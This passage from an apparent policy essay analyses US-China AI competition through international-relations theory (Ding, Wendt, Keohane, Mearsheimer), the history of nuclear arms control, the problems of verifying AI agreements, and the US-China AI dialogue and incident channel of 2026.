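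Part of the explanation may be distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

DeepSeek later denied that its R1 model had learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that its training data from the web included text written by other AI models. To the extent that Chinese companies rely on distillation, they need a stronger model to copy, so they may find it much easier to stay a few months behind American companies than to overtake them. American companies could slow them down by restricting access to their models, but they would lose some customers.

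### How technology becomes national power

Having better AI models doesn't by itself make a country more powerful. Michael Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) treats AI as an enabling technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. Its effect on the balance of power depends partly on how quickly it spreads. If companies develop it for ordinary customers, rivals can buy or imitate it, and the first country to have it may not keep its advantage for long. Military systems that have no commercial equivalent should spread more slowly.

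The other question is whether armed forces can change enough to use the technology. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies did more to work out how to fight with it. An army that buys excellent software but keeps its old way of commanding forces may gain very little.

Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). Many accounts of industrial revolutions say that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries. Ding thinks that general-purpose technologies matter more. These are technologies, such as electricity, that people use and improve across the whole economy. They take decades to raise productivity, and the country that gains most is the one that spreads them most widely, which need not be the one that invented them. Ding tests the two explanations on three cases:

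| Period | Industry that other accounts stress | Technology that Ding stresses | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First industrial revolution | Cotton textiles | Iron machinery across many trades | Britain took the lead |
| Second industrial revolution | Chemicals and electrical equipment, where Germany excelled | Machine tools and interchangeable parts | The United States overtook Britain |
| Third industrial revolution | Consumer electronics and memory chips, where Japan excelled | Computers across the economy | The United States stayed ahead of Japan |

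Skills explain much of the difference, and in each case a broad supply of competent engineers mattered more than a small elite. France had outstanding scientists in the early nineteenth century, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and adapt machines. Germany later led in advanced chemistry, while American colleges turned out large numbers of mechanical engineers who worked to common standards. In the late twentieth century, American universities trained far more people in computing than Japanese ones did.

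Three cases can't prove a general law, and each has other possible explanations, such as America's enormous domestic market. But Japan is useful as a case of failure. In the 1980s many Americans expected it to overtake the United States because it was winning in the most celebrated industries, but it never did.

If AI follows this pattern, a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models hardly matters. A Chinese factory can use a slightly outdated model, and over twenty years the number of factories that use AI well will matter more. Chip controls could still slow adoption, since firms need chips to run models as well as to train them.

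### Could a short lead compound?

None of the technologies in Ding's history sped up its own development, but AI may be doing so now. METR, a group that investigates the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, has studied this possibility at one of the leading companies and published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

AI could turn a short lead into a long one if it sped up the leader but not the follower. Suppose the follower is three months behind when AI doubles the leader's pace. After a year, the leader has made two years of progress at the old pace and the follower has made one, so the gap has grown from three months of progress to fifteen.

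But if the help comes from the models themselves, the follower should get it three months after the leader, when its own models reach the level where the leader's speed-up began. The gap then widens to six months of progress at the old pace and stays there unless the pace keeps rising. At four times the old pace, a three-month delay equals a year of progress at the old pace.

The outcome therefore depends on whether the follower can get the same speed-up. China's shortage of computing power would make this harder, and so would secrecy, because a rival can't distil a model it can't query.

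This is a serious challenge to applying Ding's theory to AI, but faster research doesn't remove the need to train workers, rebuild factories and reorganise armies. Cyberattack may be the exception, because a small team with a much better model could do great damage before the rest of the economy adopts AI.

### Wendt on how states become enemies

So far both sides of the argument have taken the rivalry for granted. In *Anarchy Is What States Make of It* (1992), Alexander Wendt asked where such rivalries come from. The paper is the best-known statement of constructivism, which holds that interaction and shared ideas form states' interests and hostilities.

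Wendt imagines two actors, Ego and Alter, who meet with no shared history and no authority above them. Ego makes a gesture, perhaps stepping forward or putting down a weapon. Alter guesses what it means and responds. Ego interprets the response and acts again. Over many rounds they form expectations about each other, and each comes to see itself as the other's enemy, rival or friend.

Wendt's two hypothetical actors, Ego and Alter, live under anarchy throughout, but anarchy doesn't determine whether they become enemies. Wendt compares their meeting to a first contact with aliens. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, people would treat the visitors as enemies. If one ship arrived with what seemed to be a message of peace, people would be wary but would have no good reason to attack.

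Wendt thus regards self-help as something states have learned and could in principle unlearn, though he accepts that this is difficult. Once two states expect hostility, each arms against the other, confirming the other's expectation. A single predatory state can also force its neighbours to look after themselves. As an example of a way out, he cites Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral concessions in the late 1980s, which were meant to change how the West saw the Soviet Union.

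Dale Copeland gave the main realist reply in *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism* (2000). He argued that friendly exchanges can reduce a state's uncertainty about another state's intentions but never remove it. The other state may be lying. Even if it is sincere today, it may have a different government in ten years, and the first state has to prepare for that now.

Wendt later pointed out that 500 British nuclear weapons worry Americans less than five North Korean ones. Similarly, Google DeepMind does much of its advanced AI research in London, and the US government doesn't regard this as a British threat. A realist can answer that Britain is an ally and much weaker than the United States, but capability clearly isn't the only thing that makes a state seem threatening. The United States and China, however, have distrusted each other for decades, and people in both countries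 already interpret AI in that light.

### Did Americans talk themselves into a race?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it spreads fear and makes cooperation look naive. If the talk leads to a real race, developers may neglect safety and the risk of conflict rises. If somebody wins, a single group or country may hold far too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh did not measure the effect of such talk, so their case for the first danger rests more on plausible argument than on data.

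In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh traced the story of an AI race between the United States and China largely to American companies, commentators and officials. He found little evidence that the Chinese government had been racing to build superintelligence. Some who promoted the story also stood to benefit, since a company can use the threat of China to argue for lighter regulation and more public support.

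Official American language became blunter over time. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI action plan "Winning the AI Race". Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, objected in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the plan treated AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. He argued that neither country can achieve true dominance.

Chinese policy gives these critics some support. In August 2025 the government launched "AI Plus", a programme to spread AI through industry, science and public services, with targets for adoption. This fits Ding's theory better than it fits a sprint to superintelligence. Beijing was also reluctant to import H200s, and accepted a shortage of chips in order to build up its own suppliers. A government that expected the decisive moment within two or three years would surely have bought every chip it could. The sacrifice was smaller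 than it looks, though, because Chinese companies could rent American chips in other countries. Even when Beijing let in the first H200s, most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

Other evidence supports the opposite view. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal for the country to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder has said the company aims to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive named superintelligence as the eventual goal. Companies don't speak for the state, but the state approves their chip imports and could take over their results. China also has a policy of moving civilian technology quickly into its armed forces, which Segal discusses as an advantage.

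The timing weakens the claim that rhetoric created the race. Sullivan had already asked for the largest possible lead when ChatGPT was released, well before Aschenbrenner and others made a race to superintelligence a common topic in Washington. People were already talking about a race by then, as the 2018 paper shows, but the October 2022 controls covered chips that already had military uses.

Realists would add that Chinese intentions matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh suggests. A data centre built to run factory software can also train a model for cyberattacks, and an outsider can't easily tell which one it is being used for. In Jervis's terms, offensive and defensive forces look alike. American officials would therefore worry about a large Chinese AI industry whatever Beijing said about its purpose, and Chinese officials have the same reason to worry about an American government that openly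 says it wants to win.

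## Can rival states agree to limit AI and keep the agreement?

Even hostile governments sometimes keep agreements with each other for decades. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane tried to explain how governments do this when nobody can force them to. He accepted most realist assumptions about anarchy and self-help, but thought they left more room for cooperation than realists believed.

Keohane used the Prisoner's Dilemma to show why. Most states expect to play it more than once, so one that cheats now may lose the benefits of cooperation for years. Suppose a state gets 3 in each round if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, and 5 if it cheats while its partner cooperates. A partner who discovers the cheating never cooperates again. If each state values the next round at a fraction d of the present one, honesty pays as long as

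3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d), which simplifies to d ≥ ½.

A state that can hide its cheating for n rounds collects 5 in each of them, and the condition becomes dⁿ ≥ ½. With d = 0.8, the agreement holds if cheating can stay secret for three rounds (0.8³ ≈ 0.51) but not four (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

Keohane argued that institutions help mainly by supplying information. An agency can monitor what its members do, and clear rules let everyone recognise a breach. Because governments deal with each other on many subjects, a reputation for cheating on one hurts a state on the others. A standing body also makes bargaining easier, since states don't have to settle the procedures again for every new deal.

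A state that cheats on an AI agreement may never be punished for it. If a year of secret work could give that state a decisive advantage, it would have little to fear from the other side's retaliation.

### Do institutions change what states do?

Mearsheimer answered the institutionalists in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994/95). He argued that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power, since strong states create them and write the rules to suit themselves. NATO held together, in his view, because its members feared the Soviet Union. He also objected that institutionalists took most of their evidence from economics, where a cheated state loses money, while in security matters it may lose a war before it can respond. He found even the economic evidence weak, since the International Energy Agency, one of Keohane's main cases, did little to help in the oil shortage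 of 1979.

Keohane and Lisa Martin replied in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (1995). They doubted that governments would have spent so much money and effort on institutions that made no difference. They agreed that powerful states build institutions for their own purposes, but argued that the institutions then affect how those states behave. Uncertainty is especially dangerous in security, so good information should be more useful there. It might even ease worries about relative gains by showing each side how much the other is gaining.

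Compliance rates cannot easily settle this question, because states choose which agreements to sign. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out in 1996 that states may keep most treaties because most treaties require little. They proposed looking at an agreement's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A promise by two landlocked countries not to build aircraft carriers would have no depth, although both would keep it.

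### Proposals for AI

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build scientific consensus about AI, another would spread access to the technology, and a third would pool researchers and computing power for work on safety. Cheating is a minor problem for these three bodies because their members would not be promising to hold back. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organisation, would set standards and could monitor whether countries followed them, somewhat as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear material. It could expose violations, but its members would have to decide how to respond.

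In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues propose using trade to penalise countries that don't enforce agreed AI standards. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies, checking that each country's regulator enforces the standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified ones, and might also refuse to sell them chips. A government that let its companies cheat would lose markets, so no world police force would be needed. Inspectors would also need to see less, because they would mostly examine the regulator. But the scheme leaves out military AI, and the penalty would work much better against a medium-sized economy than against the United States or China, which many countries could not afford to shut out.

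William MacAskill (2026) proposes that states agree in advance on a threshold that marks the beginning of an intelligence explosion. Once AI crossed it, they would hold a global convention to draft treaties while frontier development paused. This avoids asking governments to accept strict limits years before they see the need for them, but it does little about cheating in the meantime. The leading country would be best placed to know whether AI had crossed the threshold, and it would also have the strongest reason to deny it.

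In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its AI action plan, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. Li emphasised help for developing countries. Xi Jinping again called for shared rules and technical standards in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A realist would see these proposals as a rising power's attempt to gain partners and influence over standards.

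The American government distrusts such bodies in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejecting any "globalist scheme of control" over AI. Mearsheimer predicted in *Bound to Fail* (2019) that the United States and China would each lead their own institutions and use them to compete with each other. He also expected thinner institutions that included both powers, partly to manage arms control, so even he doesn't think rivalry rules out every agreement.

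### The nuclear record

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to control nuclear weapons almost as soon as they existed. In June 1946 the American envoy Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and inspections afterwards. Each side wanted the other to take the risk of going first, and Stalin was already building his own bomb.

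The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963. The treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Small underground tests were easy to confuse with earthquakes. The Americans had asked for about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, but Nikita Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would accept no more than three. So the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty, and both countries continued them. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow the arms race.

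Satellites made the next step, the SALT agreement of 1972, possible. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide launchers from them. They did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both added more. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed the same day, required more of them. Each gave up the option of defending its whole territory and accepted a limit of two defended sites, later reduced to one.

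The Soviet Union cheated on the ABM Treaty. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The United States could safely wait because one radar could not protect the Soviet Union from thousands of warheads. In 2002 the United States used the treaty's withdrawal clause to leave because it wanted to build missile defences.

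The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a better case for the realists. It banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons programme after signing it.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had much stronger checks. It took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads, and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. It limited the two largest arsenals for fifteen years but could not survive the collapse of relations between the two countries.

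China never joined these limits. In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders announced no arms control talks and set no date for the dialogue. China has consistently refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

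### Inspections can reveal too much

Arms races waste money on both sides, yet states rarely agree to stop them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that agreements are rare because the inspection needed to catch cheating may also show a rival where to strike. Suppose inspectors must see 30% of a country's military sites to detect a violation reliably, and the country becomes vulnerable once they have seen 50%. Any level of inspection between the two will work. If the country instead becomes vulnerable at 20%, no level is acceptable, even if both sides are honest and would prefer a deal to an arms race.

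Iraq in the 1990s shows the danger of accepting inspections. UN inspectors were looking for banned weapons, but American intelligence also used the inspections to learn about Saddam Hussein's security forces. When the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, they hit some of the units that protected him. Saddam therefore had reason to obstruct inspectors even when he had few banned weapons left to hide.

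In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technology with both military and civilian uses. They ask how easily an outsider can tell these uses apart, and how closely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely, and if the technology is also widely integrated, a closer look exposes many other secrets. Agreements are hardest to reach when both conditions hold.

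AI has both, though much depends on what a treaty would limit. Advanced chips and data centres are physical objects, but a model's weights are numbers set during training, and a thief can copy them like any other file.

| | Can outsiders find it? | Can they tell what it is used for? | What might inspection give away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Often. Few factories can make them, but smugglers can move them. | No. The same chip can serve a bank or an army. | How much computing power a country has, and where |
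| Large data centres | Usually. They need a great deal of power and cooling. | Not from outside | Commercial and military work at the site |
| Model weights | No | Only by testing the model | The model itself, if an inspector can copy it |

Chips are therefore the most promising thing to count, and they are easiest to count in data centres. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they are training. Developers would keep records of each training run, which inspectors could later compare with the fingerprints on a sample of chips. In principle, inspectors could check whether a run had broken the rules without taking a copy of the model. This would widen the gap between Coe and Vaynman's two thresholds. But the chips would need secure hardware that both governments trusted, and neither government could be sure that the other had declared all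 its chips.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. A missile launcher counted as one launcher in both 1972 and 1980, but better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips, so a limit on computing power loosens over time. Limits on AI could also cost private companies far more than limits on missiles did.

Speed may be the most serious difference between limiting AI and limiting nuclear weapons. American negotiators in the 1980s asked whether they would detect a dangerous violation early enough to respond, which was a sensible standard for weapons that took years to build. Someone who stole a model's weights could start using them within days. If AI is speeding up AI research, inspectors who arrive twice a year might come too late. But AI chips have an unusually narrow supply chain, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing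 them. That gives a few governments more control over the supply of chips than they ever had over uranium.

### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have not yet reached any agreement on AI that would require inspections. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to open talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The American officials raised concerns about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks while Biden was in office.

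In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this its policy, so it gave up nothing. China had not said so publicly before and gave up slightly more, but it had no known plan to hand that decision to a machine. Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its word.

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first of four meetings that he and Xi planned for the year. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) describes new boards for trade and investment that came out of these contacts. Keohane would expect such repeated dealings to help the two states cooperate, but they did not hold their first AI dialogue within the trade talks until September, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports.

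The American tone that month was hardly conciliatory. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Less than two weeks later, he proposed a system for the two governments to alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the discussion did not include chip export controls. Those controls were the American measure that hurt China most.

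Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and the White House announced an agreement on AI late that night. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House's text and that of China's State Council. The White House called the new forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". China's State Council called it an "AI Dialogue" and said the exchange would be "in November 2026". Both also promised a channel for reporting incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists the AI agreement seventh of eight items.

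Neither text limits any model, chip or data centre. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel. Stan reports that Kratsios insisted dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

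A realist would expect this kind of promise, which requires states to give up almost nothing. But an incident channel can still be useful, because neither country gains if the other mistakes an accident for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly they communicated, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. Such a link requires little trust, but it works only if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. The September agreement also included a promise to conclude a memorandum on military crisis communication "as soon as possible".

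The channel's drawback would appear only when a government used it. A government that reported a dangerous failure would show its rival how capable its models were and where its defences were weak. This is the same problem Coe and Vaynman describe. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send an alert or how to respond to one. The Brookings researcher Kyle Chan suggested starting with technical information that reveals little.

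On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be more useful than another statement of principle, though testing methods are much less sensitive than test results. The dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

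A week later the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange or said who would staff the channel. There is no clear public record that officials held the exchange before the month ended. The governments could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue.

That conversation, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit of 18–19 November, produced little on AI. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump opposed global regulation but also called for cooperation. EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in the Chinese account of their meeting. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were good. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026)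 reports that Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired APEC's senior officials, spoke of an "important consensus" on AI among the members. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with Putin, which covers nuclear war, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court but does not mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) prints the full text.
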